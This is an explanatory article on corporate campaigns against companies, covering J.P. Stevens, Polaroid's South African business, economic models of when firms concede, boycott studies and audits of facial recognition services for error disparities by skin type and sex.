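# Corporate campaigns against technology firms over safety, equity and jobs

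## What a corporate campaign is

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to change a company's conduct by pressuring it directly or through those it depends on. Campaigners may be the company's own staff, trade unions, charities, investors or a mixture of these. They pick a company (the target), ask it for a specific change (the demand) and try to make refusing worse for the company than agreeing. A concession is a change the company then announces, whether or not it carries it out. Campaigners have used the method against textile mills, banks and restaurant chains. Since the late 2010s they have increasingly used it against technology firms, over what the firms' products do, whom the products disadvantage and how the firms treat their workers.

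Lobbyists ask the state to change the rules for everybody, plaintiffs ask a court to enforce existing rules, and strikers put pressure on an employer by stopping work and cutting output. A corporate campaign may use any of these methods, but it doesn't require a new law, a breach of an existing one or a work stoppage. The dispute that gave corporate campaigns their name shows the difference well, because the unions involved tried nearly everything.

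### Ray Rogers and J.P. Stevens

J.P. Stevens was the second-largest textile company in the United States, with most of its plants in the largely non-union South. Unions began trying to organise its workers in 1963, and Minchin (2005), in *Organizing a Labor Law Violator*, traced how the usual methods fell short. The company lost fifteen labour-law cases between 1965 and 1976 and paid about $1.3 million in back pay to some 300 workers, an amount it was evidently willing to pay. A bill to make union recognition easier passed the House of Representatives, but a Senate filibuster blocked it in 1978. Union strategists thought the company was too large for a strike to work.

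Ray Rogers, who worked for the Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union, devised a different approach and called it a corporate campaign. He argued in Business and Society Review's *How to Confront Corporations* that a company cannot survive without credit and other firms willing to deal with it. Banks and insurers could therefore pressure J.P. Stevens into changing when its own workers could not, but they would do so only once the dispute had begun to hurt them too.

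Rogers started with the boards of directors. Stevens's chairman and one of its directors, the head of the cosmetics firm Avon, also sat on the board of Manufacturers Hanover, a bank where unions kept pension money and deposits. Some unions began to withdraw funds once they learned of the connection, and the press wrote that $1 billion was at risk. The bank dropped both men in 1978, and Avon's head left the Stevens board a couple of weeks later. Rogers then targeted Stevens's lenders. Insurance companies had supplied $190 million of the $230 million that Stevens owed, and the largest of them, Metropolitan Life, faced a threat that dissidents would run for its own board. According to Rogers, pressure from Metropolitan finally made Stevens give in.

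When Stevens signed a contract with the union on 19 October 1980, its negotiators insisted on a clause in which the union promised not to wage any "corporate campaign" against the company again. People at the union called it the "Ray Rogers clause", according to Corporate Campaign, the organisation Rogers has run since 1981. The clause is probably the best evidence that the method hurt Stevens, since companies seldom bargain for protection from a tactic that does not bother them.

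The campaign's gains are open to question. The labour movement spent more than $30 million on the twenty-year effort and, by Minchin's count, organised about 7 per cent of the workforce. He also points to a new chief executive, who took over in 1980 and wanted a truce, and he found that the campaign had made recruitment in the mills harder, because managers could tell workers that the union was out to destroy their jobs. Stevens also objected on principle. In remarks that Corporate Campaign reprinted, its spokesman accused the union of seeking through the business world what it had failed to get from the company's own employees. That objection is weaker because Stevens had not left its employees free to choose. In the first four months of the drive, it had illegally fired 69 of them for union activity.

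### Levers and grounds

A lever is a group that the target depends on and that campaigners can use to put pressure on it. Rogers worked mostly through lenders and directors, but the levers on a technology firm are somewhat different.

Employees can refuse a project, leave for a competitor or tell outsiders what they know, and any of these can quickly hurt a firm that depends on scarce engineers. Shareholders can sell, vote against directors or put a request to a vote at the annual meeting, though in the United States that vote is usually advisory. Users can close their accounts, which deprives a social network of revenue and of the activity that draws other users in. Advertisers, who provide most of the revenue of some of the largest platforms, can stop buying space at short notice. Suppliers can withhold things that a software firm cannot make for itself, such as chips, computing capacity,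 a place in an app store or, as with Stevens's insurers, credit. Officials can cancel contracts, open investigations or threaten new rules. A campaigner who asks an official to do this is acting much like a lobbyist, but is trying to change what one company does and doesn't necessarily need a new law.

Workers who help a campaign put pressure on their employer may face retaliation. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers among American technology workers for *The Future of Tech Labor*, and describe retaliation, including dismissals and mass layoffs, as increasingly common. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer have even more to lose.

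The grievances behind these campaigns fall roughly under safety, equity and employment. Safety grievances concern the danger that a product, or a customer's use of it, poses to people. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to build software that analyses drone footage. Google workers petitioned against it, though many would have called their objection one of conscience as much as of safety. Equity grievances concern some groups being treated worse than others. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Employment grievances concern pay, job security and the right to organise. In 2019 workers at HCL America, a contractor to Google,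 won the first technology union that the federal labour board recognised.

A single campaign can have several grounds. The earliest well-documented campaign against a technology firm had several, and it began six years before Rogers named the method.

### Polaroid and the pass system

Polaroid, an instant-camera maker in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a liberal reputation. It had sold its products in South Africa since 1938, later through a local distributor called Frank & Hirsch, and the country accounted for less than half of one per cent of its business. In 1970, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, two Black employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the South African government was using Polaroid products to make photographs for passbooks. Every Black South African had to carry one of these twenty-page documents at all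 times or face arrest, and the apartheid state used them to control where people lived and worked. Hunter and Williams formed a group and began handing out flyers.

Polaroid replied at once, telling staff in a memo of 6 October that it had never sold its ID-2 system, which made sealed photo identity cards on the spot, for use in the pass programme. About 65 machines had gone to South African employers and to the army and air force. The company conceded that photographers were using commercially bought Polaroid film for some passbook pictures. Two days later more than 200 people, most of them Polaroid employees, rallied outside its offices. The Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970) demanded that the company leave South Africa completely, state its position on apartheid publicly in both the United States and South Africa, and give its profits from South Africa to African liberation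 movements.

Within two weeks, Polaroid promised to stop selling anything that might serve the apartheid programme, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). This fell well short of leaving South Africa, and on 27 October the group called for a worldwide boycott.

Polaroid argued for staying in South Africa in full-page newspaper advertisements. It asked whether withdrawal would put Black people out of work, and whether a company might do more good by using its influence. It sent four employees, two Black and two white, to South Africa for ten days to ask people there. One of them, Chuck Jones, reported a view among Black South Africans that if nobody could stop the pass system, instant film at least meant less time standing in the sun. Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, feared that if the company gave in, "a series of new demands" would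 follow. In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment. It would stay, but its distributor would stop selling to the government, raise the pay of non-white staff and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would also pay for the schooling of about 500 Black students and review the results after a year.

Meanwhile, the campaign was losing its first source of pressure, the workers inside the company. Polaroid had no union. Hunter recalled in WGBH's *Polaroid Worker Who Protested Company's Ties to Apartheid South Africa* (2019) that managers called workers in and told them that they and their relatives would lose their jobs if they joined the campaign. In February 1971 Polaroid suspended her for taking part in a "deliberate campaign calculated to damage the well-being of a company", according to a letter quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading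 Boycott*. It later fired her. The group then campaigned from outside, with secret help from current employees, and appealed to users and officials. Hunter testified at the United Nations and appeared with Williams before Congress. After a year of boycott, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1971) put Polaroid's lost sales at $15 million, though it had a strong incentive to credit the boycott with any fall. The group then became less active, and Polaroid continued to do business in South Africa.

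A photocopied delivery note reopened the matter. Indrus Naidoo, a former employee of Frank & Hirsch, arranged for it to reach the United States in October 1975. It listed two kinds of Polaroid film for delivery that September to the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, the office that ran the passbooks. The note went to an activist group, the American Committee on Africa, and then to the *Boston Globe*, which publicized it widely in November 1977. Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed that the distributor had been hiding its government sales, according to *Polaroid Ends SA Sales* in the magazine *Southern Africa* (1978). The distributor had sent the bills through a Johannesburg drugstore and the goods in unmarked cartons. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa. GBH's *Say Brother; Polaroid in South Africa* calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave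 for political reasons.

Jelonnek (2019), in *Polaroid in Südafrika*, searched for a passbook that matched the format of the ID-2 machine and found none, so the campaign's most dramatic accusation, about the machine, remains unproven. The campaign was right that Polaroid film was used for passbook photographs, but the scale is uncertain. Polaroid employees who defended the company said its film was used for 10 per cent of them, while the campaign said that Polaroid had admitted to about 20 per cent.

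### Announced, carried out, lasting

Whether the Polaroid campaign succeeded depends on which promise is judged and when. It helps to ask separately whether the company announced a concession, whether it followed through and whether the concession lasted.

Polaroid's promise to stop selling to the South African government would have looked like a win in 1971, but it was being broken by 1975 at the latest, apparently without head office knowing. Polaroid did keep its promise to fund Black education in South Africa, giving much of the money through a Black-run educational association, but the funding did not last because the government banned the association in 1977. Polaroid's final withdrawal ended its direct sales to South Africa. However, the company had not told its distributors in other countries to stop supplying South Africa, and finding out how much film still arrived would have required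 tracing it across borders.

It also matters that the proof of the breach came from a distributor's former employee, who had a photocopy, even though Polaroid had promised to look closely at its experiment after a year. Two years passed between the delivery note and the withdrawal.

Polaroid's partial concession in 1971 also influenced other companies. *Southern Africa* described it as the model for American companies that wanted to stay in South Africa. The State Department recommended the approach to the more than 350 operating there, and in March 1977 twelve multinationals signed a similar code, the Sullivan Principles. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, credits the experiment with inspiring that code, but also with leading other companies to question their presence and students to demand divestment. These effects are compatible, because the concession gave other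 companies a respectable reason to stay until its failure removed much of the case for doing so.

### A three-stage account

To describe how corporate campaigns usually run, the management scholars Waldron, Navis, Karam and Markman compared successful and failed campaigns by groups such as Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals against firms including Home Depot and McDonald's. Their paper, *Toward a Theory of Activist-Driven Responsible Innovation*, divides a campaign into initiation, translation and intensification, according to Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns*.

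In the first stage, initiation, activists argue that society no longer accepts a practice common across an industry, and firms answer that the practice is normal. In the second, translation, activists hold a particular firm responsible, and the firm disputes its part. In the third, intensification, activists increase the pressure, and the firm moves from disputing the charge to resisting the change they demand. Ethical and legal arguments matter most during initiation. Stigma and charges of hypocrisy are more effective in the two later stages, while praise for early adopters and arguments about commercial benefit work best during translation.

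Polaroid's replies closely match these descriptions but came in a different order. The company disputed its responsibility in the October memo, then pointed out in the November advertisement that several hundred other American firms did business in South Africa. The stages may be more useful as a list of arguments to expect than as a prediction of their order.

The scholars also studied why campaigns fail, which was difficult because activists tend to leave defeats out of their own histories. Loosely structured companies, such as franchises, resisted campaigns better, as did firms that had faced one before. Changing the message partway through badly hurt campaigns, as did tactics that were too timid or too aggressive. Williams may have both changed his message and been too aggressive before Congress in 1971, when he moved from passbooks to the charge that Polaroid meant to put the whole American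 population under surveillance. Jelonnek doubts that this helped the group's credibility.

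## Choosing a company and judging whether it will give way

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, chose Ford as the carmaker to press for more action on climate change, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, give RAN's reasons. Ford relied mainly on one prominent American brand while General Motors had nine, so a campaign could damage Ford's name more easily. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, sympathised with environmental causes, yet the company had gone back on a pledge to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent. Other groups were already campaigning against Ford, and its fleet had the lowest fuel economy of any American carmaker's.

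Only the fuel economy figure is much of a guide to the harm Ford was doing. The other reasons concern how easily a campaign could hurt the company and how readily its managers would give in.

### Two costs

Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, explained the local victories of the American civil rights movement by comparing two costs. The concession cost is what the target loses by granting the demand, and the disruption cost is what it loses if the campaign goes on. He had applied the same approach to businesses in a 2006 article. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses he predicts. A target gives way if its disruption cost is high and its concession cost is low, and resists if the reverse is true. If both costs are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it follows local custom.

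Department stores in the segregated South invited Black customers to shop but refused to seat them at the lunch counter. In late 1959 the owners of two Nashville stores turned down a request to serve them there, saying it would lose the stores more business than it gained. The following February, Black students began occupying lunch counters across the South, and the conflict put off white shoppers too. Nashville's stores gave way on 11 May 1960. National chains mostly held back until they could see that the losses would continue, according to Fortune's *From black to transgender rights* (2016).

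The owners had overestimated their concession cost. Fortune reports that most newly desegregated businesses found white customers' reaction far milder than they had feared, if they noticed one at all. Wright argues in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that desegregation was extremely good for Southern business, though few firms would adopt it until forced. Companies act on the cost they expect, so showing that a change would cost little may help a campaign as much as another picket line.

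Some of that expected cost came from acting alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains, Woolworth and Kress, would not desegregate unless local stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". Six Nashville stores solved this problem by desegregating on the same day. Both cases come from *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015), which also tested whether the sit-ins worked.

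Biggs and Andrews collected data on 334 Southern cities, 66 of which had sit-ins between February and mid-April 1960. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had desegregated at least one lunch counter. Because students may have protested where change was coming anyway, Biggs and Andrews controlled for the strength of local civil rights groups, white voting patterns, Black incomes and other factors. A sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five, and sit-ins in nearby cities also raised the odds. In the 1960 data, a local white racial organisation cut the odds of desegregation by five-sixths, as one would expect if store owners feared that white customers would retaliate.

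This is unusually good evidence that protest causes concessions, because it includes 268 cities without early sit-ins for comparison. It may not apply to every company, because the stores were highly visible and already depended on Black customers, and the protests spread fast.

Luders's account also assumes that targets weigh the consequences of conceding and refusing. Turner and De Fazio applied it to William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister in 1968. Civil rights marches gave him strong reason to concede, but his loyalist supporters gave him strong reason to refuse, so the account predicts that he would waver. He resisted throughout, even after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the account should also include ideology and emotion.

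### The fear of the next demand

Baron and Diermeier treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activists demand a change, promise a reward r if the company makes it, and threaten harm h if it refuses. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit under its current practices and π(x_D) for its profit after meeting the demand. The company concedes only if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The profit a company gives up by conceding can't exceed the reward and the harm combined. Activists seldom have much of a reward to offer, so they rely mostly on the threat of harm. RAN, for example, doubted that its praise did companies any good. Baron and Diermeier also account for the chance that activists can't raise enough money to carry out their offer, by multiplying both the reward, r, and the harm, h, by the probability that they can. Without a reward, the profit the company gives up must be no larger than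 the expected harm.

Companies also consider how their response to one campaign will affect the next. In the model, activists make bigger demands and bigger threats when they believe a company is soft. A soft company therefore has a reason to act tough, for example by fighting lawsuits it could settle for less, so activism can make some companies behave worse.

Fear of further demands helps explain why Polaroid would not leave South Africa in 1970, even though that market was small, and why J.P. Stevens insisted on its "Ray Rogers clause". Campaigners can reduce this fear by building a reputation for leaving companies alone once they comply. But one group's promise doesn't bind the others, and Ford had to worry about at least three groups besides RAN.

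### A worked example

These ideas fit into one inequality. Let C be the concession cost, K the cost of inviting further demands, L the disruption cost if the campaign lasts, and p the chance that it does last. A company that weighs only these things gives way when

C + K < p × L.

In a hypothetical example, campaigners want a change that would cost a company $20 million. A lasting campaign would cost it $200 million, but its managers think there is only a 15 per cent chance of one, so their expected loss from refusing is $30 million (0.15 × $200 million). If they foresee no further demands, they concede, because $20 million is less than $30 million. If they think conceding will attract other campaigners, at a cost of $15 million, the total cost of conceding is $35 million, so they refuse.

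The campaigners have four ways to change the answer. They could persuade the managers that the chance of a lasting campaign is above 17.5 per cent, or raise the threatened loss above about $233 million. They could also trim the demand until it costs less than $15 million, or bring K below $10 million by credibly promising to stop.

The campaigners' funding affects p directly. RAN expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it ran no more than three at once. A company has less reason to hope the protests will stop if it knows its opponent can pay for five years of them.

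The inequality leaves out the important option of waiting. Suppose K is zero and holding out for three months would cost the company $5 million but reveal whether the campaign was going to last. The company could then concede only if it was. Waiting would cost $5 million plus a 15 per cent chance of paying $20 million, or $8 million in expectation, compared with $20 million for conceding at once. Conceding at once is cheaper only if the early damage exceeds $17 million or the campaigners will ask for much more later. A company therefore has little reason to settle early with a campaign that builds slowly, even when it expects to lose a long fight.

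RAN's campaign against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects is at least consistent with this. Citigroup held out for three years and lost. Bank of America, one of the next targets, conceded immediately, and JP Morgan Chase conceded after a year. The other banks had presumably learned something about p from Citigroup's defeat.

### What boycotts did to companies

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, tried to measure the disruption. He searched five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States from 1990 to 2005. He found 133 boycotts, some against several companies at once, and had complete enough data to analyse 177 cases. About 25 per cent of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

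King first used each company's returns over an earlier 239-day period to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. He then compared expected and actual returns on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after, leaving out cases where other big company news, such as an earnings report, came out in those two days. On average the shares did 0.46 per cent worse than expected. For a company worth $100 billion that would be $460 million, far more than many demands would cost to grant, though two days of returns can't show whether the price recovered.

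The size of the boycotters' organisation, a street demonstration and a celebrity's support made no detectable difference to this first fall, but the choice of company did. Shares fell more at larger companies and less at those with plentiful cash or a high place on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. All the factors together explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The boycotters had much more influence over later coverage, which King measured by counting further newspaper articles over the next six months or until the company conceded. Large organisations drew coverage at more than ten times the rate of informal groups, and a celebrity endorsement nearly quadrupled the rate. Companies near the top of the *Fortune* list received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. When a new story appeared, each earlier article about a boycott took roughly another 0.5 to 0.7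 percentage points off the company's share return. An admired company's share price therefore has some protection at first, but the company also attracts more coverage, which erodes that protection.

The amount of newspaper coverage also predicted which companies gave in, but whether it was favourable or hostile to the company made no difference. A fall in share price seemed to make a concession more likely, but this relationship was not statistically significant once King accounted for the number of newspaper reports. Support from public figures raised the likelihood of a concession. Naming several companies in one boycott lowered it, which is a reason to pick a single target.

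Earlier trouble made companies more vulnerable. King (2008) found, in boycotts from the same period, that media attention worked best against companies whose reputation or sales had recently declined. A columnist at *The Wall Street Journal* similarly attributed RAN's success with the banks to three years of financial scandal. Baron and Diermeier add that RAN had started its campaign two years before the scandals became public, so it was lucky in its timing as well as skilful in choosing its targets.

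Street protest seems to affect investors too. According to Biggs and Andrews, a 2007 study by King and Sarah Soule found that demonstrations lowered share returns over a period of weeks. King notes that the fall was larger when protesters revealed something investors didn't already know. Biggs and Andrews caution that such work shows that protest imposes a cost, but not that the cost is big enough to make a company change.

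Dixon, Martin and Nau (2016), in *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, studied which combinations of conditions led corporate campaigns of the 1990s and early 2000s to succeed. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the mix of conditions present and looks for mixes that recur among cases with similar outcomes. Far-reaching protest helped activists when they chose highly visible companies, and when it came with supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. Several combinations led to success, and several led to outcomes that suited the company.

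Lost sales are a less reliable part of L than campaigners tend to assume. King said in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern IPR, 2017) that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, because people keep their shopping habits and many boycotters were never customers. Soule, in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021), gives two exceptions, a 4.7 per cent fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and a $50 million loss for the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom in a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. She was arguing that they do, so these are probably among the stronger cases.

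A boycotted company can also lose political support. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, found that boycotted companies gave less to election campaigns afterwards and that politicians returned a larger share of what they did give. A later version of the research, summarised in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*, also measured government contracts and invitations to testify before Congress. McDonnell et al. report that both fell after boycotts.

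### Reading the one-in-four figure

The 25 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of a new campaign's chance of success, because King's sample contains only boycotts that reached a national newspaper, and the many that nobody noticed presumably did worse. Activists also pick companies they expect to yield, as RAN did with Ford, so the same tactics might fail against a company chosen at random.

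Some omissions lower the figure instead. Lowe's, a chain of home-improvement stores, agreed to RAN's demands on timber before the group had run a single advertisement, and companies that give in that early don't appear in a set of boycotts. King also counted only concessions made within six months, so Citigroup, which gave in after three years, would count as having refused. But he counted a public promise to meet the demands as a concession, so a promise that the company later broke would still count as a win.

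A concession that follows a boycott may have another cause. J.P. Stevens, for example, signed its contract in the same year that it got a new chief executive who wanted a truce. King's results on share prices and coverage changed little when he adjusted for the kinds of company that attract boycotts, but statistical adjustment can't show what managers were already planning.

The age of the data also matters, because most of the boycotts took place before social media. Their targets included Toyota, Burger King and Disney, but few were technology firms. Nearly a quarter of the boycotts were over religious grievances, often about what companies showed or sponsored on television.

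### Good reasons to refuse

A company can have good reasons to refuse a campaign's demands. The simplest is that most controversies pass. In 2011 King advised highly regarded companies to concede early, before the coverage overwhelmed them. By 2017 he thought targets might do better to "wait it out", because so many groups were announcing boycotts that the public could no longer follow any single dispute for long. In the worked example, this change corresponds to a lower p.

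Competition is another reason, because a company that raises its own costs while its rivals do nothing may lose business to them. After Citigroup conceded, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same, and RAN accepted. The risk of losing business is smaller if the campaigners press the company's rivals next, but the company has to take that partly on trust.

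Conceding can also anger people on the other side. Luders found that Southern store owners feared boycotts by white customers, and a modern company may face organised groups with opposite demands. Any concession to one group then provokes another, so C and K can both be large even when the change itself costs little.

The demand may be wrong. Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion, because the company ends up worse off whether it accepts or refuses, and they note that successful campaigns can reduce investment in an industry. That is a benefit if the industry was doing harm and a loss otherwise, but the inequality is the same in both cases. Publicity put pressure on both Burger King and Toyota, whatever the merits of the complaints against them. In 1990 a Christian group's boycott over sex and violence on television led Burger King to buy newspaper advertisements defending "traditional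 American values". In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition got Toyota to withdraw an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes.

Some managers refuse campaigners' demands on principle. Baron and Diermeier call such a company recalcitrant, and in their model no threat makes it give in. Campaigners can't always tell a recalcitrant company from one that is bluffing, and they may take several years to find out.

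### How technology firms differ

The studies cover few technology firms, so applying the findings to them takes some guesswork. Technology firms have many of the features that made companies vulnerable in King's data. The largest are famous and often admired, so a campaign against them is news. They also tend to have plenty of cash, which softened the first fall in share price for the companies studied. But in King's data, companies with more cash were slightly more likely to concede, perhaps because they could afford to.

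Reliance on scarce staff probably raises L the most. Baron and Diermeier list turning students against a company's recruiters as one of the harms activists can inflict, and this would hurt a firm competing for a few hundred specialists much more than it would a restaurant chain. A handful of resignations may also delay a product, though the threat weakens when firms are laying people off.

Founder control works against campaigners. A fall in the share price makes a founder poorer, but angry shareholders can't remove a founder who holds most of the votes. The company's response then depends heavily on one person's convictions, and the cost model is at its least reliable, as it was with William Craig. But a sympathetic founder could also grant a demand that a cautious board would have rejected.

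Network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people use it, make a boycott less likely to last but more damaging if it does. Someone who leaves a social network alone loses touch with friends and costs the company almost nothing, so most boycotts of social networks will fail. If enough people do leave, the service becomes less useful to those who remain, which can lead more of them to leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a boycott of a social network has a 2 per cent chance of lasting but would then cost the company $1 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million. A boycott of a ride-hailing app might have a 30 per cent chance of lasting and cost $50 million, for an expected loss of $15 million. The expected losses are similar, but the social network's managers will nearly always be right to expect the boycott to fail.

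The number of substitutes matters in a similar way. Customers of a dominant search engine or a leading chipmaker may have no comparable alternative, so a campaign has to rely on staff, investors or officials. People can switch ride-hailing apps in a minute, which makes a boycott easier to join. But easy switching also raises the concession cost, because a firm that makes its product slower or more expensive to satisfy campaigners may lose customers to a rival that has promised nothing. This is a particular worry for AI developers.

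Many technology firms sell mainly to other businesses and have no public reputation to damage. RAN faced this problem with the timber company Boise Cascade, so it targeted the company's customers. It began with the copy-shop chain Kinko's and with Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain, and then turned to Lowe's, preparing advertisements aimed at the women who, according to its data, made most decisions about home remodelling. Once all three retailers had committed to giving up products from old-growth forests, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market and agreed to stop logging in those forests.

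## Proving the harm and wording the demand

After choosing a company, campaigners have to show that it is doing harm and say what it should do instead. Polaroid's critics could prove that photographers used its film for passbooks, but not that anyone used its ID-2 machine for them. They also demanded that Polaroid withdraw completely from South Africa, which was much more than it would grant at the time. Campaigns over facial recognition since 2018 are better examples of both tasks, because researchers tested the products before and after the publicity, and campaigners made several different demands of the same companies.

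Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing a face in a picture with stored faces. Related programs guess a person's age, sex or mood. By 2018 Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and others were selling access to such software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a photograph and get back an answer. A researcher could sign up like any other customer and test the software.

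### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three of these services distinguished men from women: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru worked for Microsoft's own research arm.

The usual test photographs were a poor measure of how well the services worked on dark-skinned people. Light-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one leading collection and 86 per cent of another, so a service could do badly on everyone else and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, together, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point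 scale. The researchers classed the three darkest types, which made up 46 per cent of the set, as darker-skinned.

For each group, the researchers calculated the share of faces that each service assigned to the wrong sex. The three services were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

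To check whether the African portraits were just worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin colours. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers did not blame skin colour alone, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

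On 19 December 2017 they also sent the paper to all three companies, with the company names removed, and told them when it would come out. Computer security researchers similarly give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. By then IBM was preparing a new version, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results together with her own. IBM took 66 days to release its new version, Microsoft took 189 and Face++ took 190.

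Advance notice gives a company time to prepare excuses as well as fix the problem. But it also makes it harder for the company to complain that it was caught by surprise, and a fixed publication date stops it from using the notice to suppress the findings.

### Named and unnamed companies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and a small facial recognition firm called Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each service handled worst and best. In 2018, all five companies' services had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

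| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Raji and Buolamwini give these falls with a per cent sign, but they are differences between two rates. IBM's error rate, for example, roughly halved, from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.37 per cent and Kairos's was 22.50 per cent, while neither company misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

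The comparison shows that companies could fix much of the problem within seven months without making their services worse for other people. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The comparison is weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also had specific reasons for choosing them. They picked Amazon because of its sales to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so one of the two companies the audit had not named was already paying attention to it. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit caused the improvement.

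Companies may also have tuned their software to this test. The researchers had not released the photographs, but their paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it, and IBM made its own version. IBM reported an error of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women, against the 16.97 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. Much of the difference probably arose because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

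A later test makes it more likely that publicity mattered. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had included. By October 2019, about nine months after *Actionable Auditing* had named Amazon, the company's accuracy at telling men from women differed by only half a percentage point between its best and worst groups. Clarifai's differed by 19.1 points. Amazon's two results aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier test used parliamentary portraits, but once again the company that hadn't been named did much worse.

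The improvement was narrow. On the same test, Microsoft's and Amazon's systems each had a gap of about 29 points between their best and worst groups when guessing a person's age. Some of that gap may reflect the celebrities' real ages, which differed between groups. Still, Raji and colleagues suspected that audits may push companies to fix only the task that the auditors publish.

Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming several rivals at once had helped, because no company wanted to be the one left behind. In King's boycott data, however, naming several companies lowered the chance of a concession. The difference may be due to what the companies were asked to do. Customers prefer a more accurate product, so a company that improves its software first may take enough business from its rivals to profit from conceding. But a company that stops selling to the police loses that business to its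 rivals.

### Amazon and the police

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, published records it had obtained from local governments about Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the sheriff of Washington County in Oregon and the city of Orlando had become customers in 2017. The county had built a database of at least 300,000 arrest photographs and an app that deputies could use to search it. Amazon had advised both customers and had promised Orlando free consulting.

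The ACLU had asked the two governments for any rules on how officials could use the service and for evidence that they had consulted residents. Neither government produced any. The ACLU had raised its concerns with Amazon before publication, and Amazon removed a mention of police body cameras from its website but apparently did nothing else.

On 22 May a coalition including the ACLU wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to "take Rekognition off the table for governments" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). The coalition objected to surveillance itself and barely mentioned error rates. It argued that police could use the service to identify protesters and that federal officials could use it to track immigrants.

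The campaign's most famous evidence, however, was about errors. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) described a test, costing $12.33, in which the ACLU used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about one in twenty. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. Members of colour were therefore about two and a half times as likely as white members to be falsely matched, though 28 cases allow only a rough estimate.

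Because the test used members of Congress, its errors personally affected people with power over Amazon. The ACLU reported that two of the falsely matched members, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, demanded a meeting with Bezos on the day the results were published.

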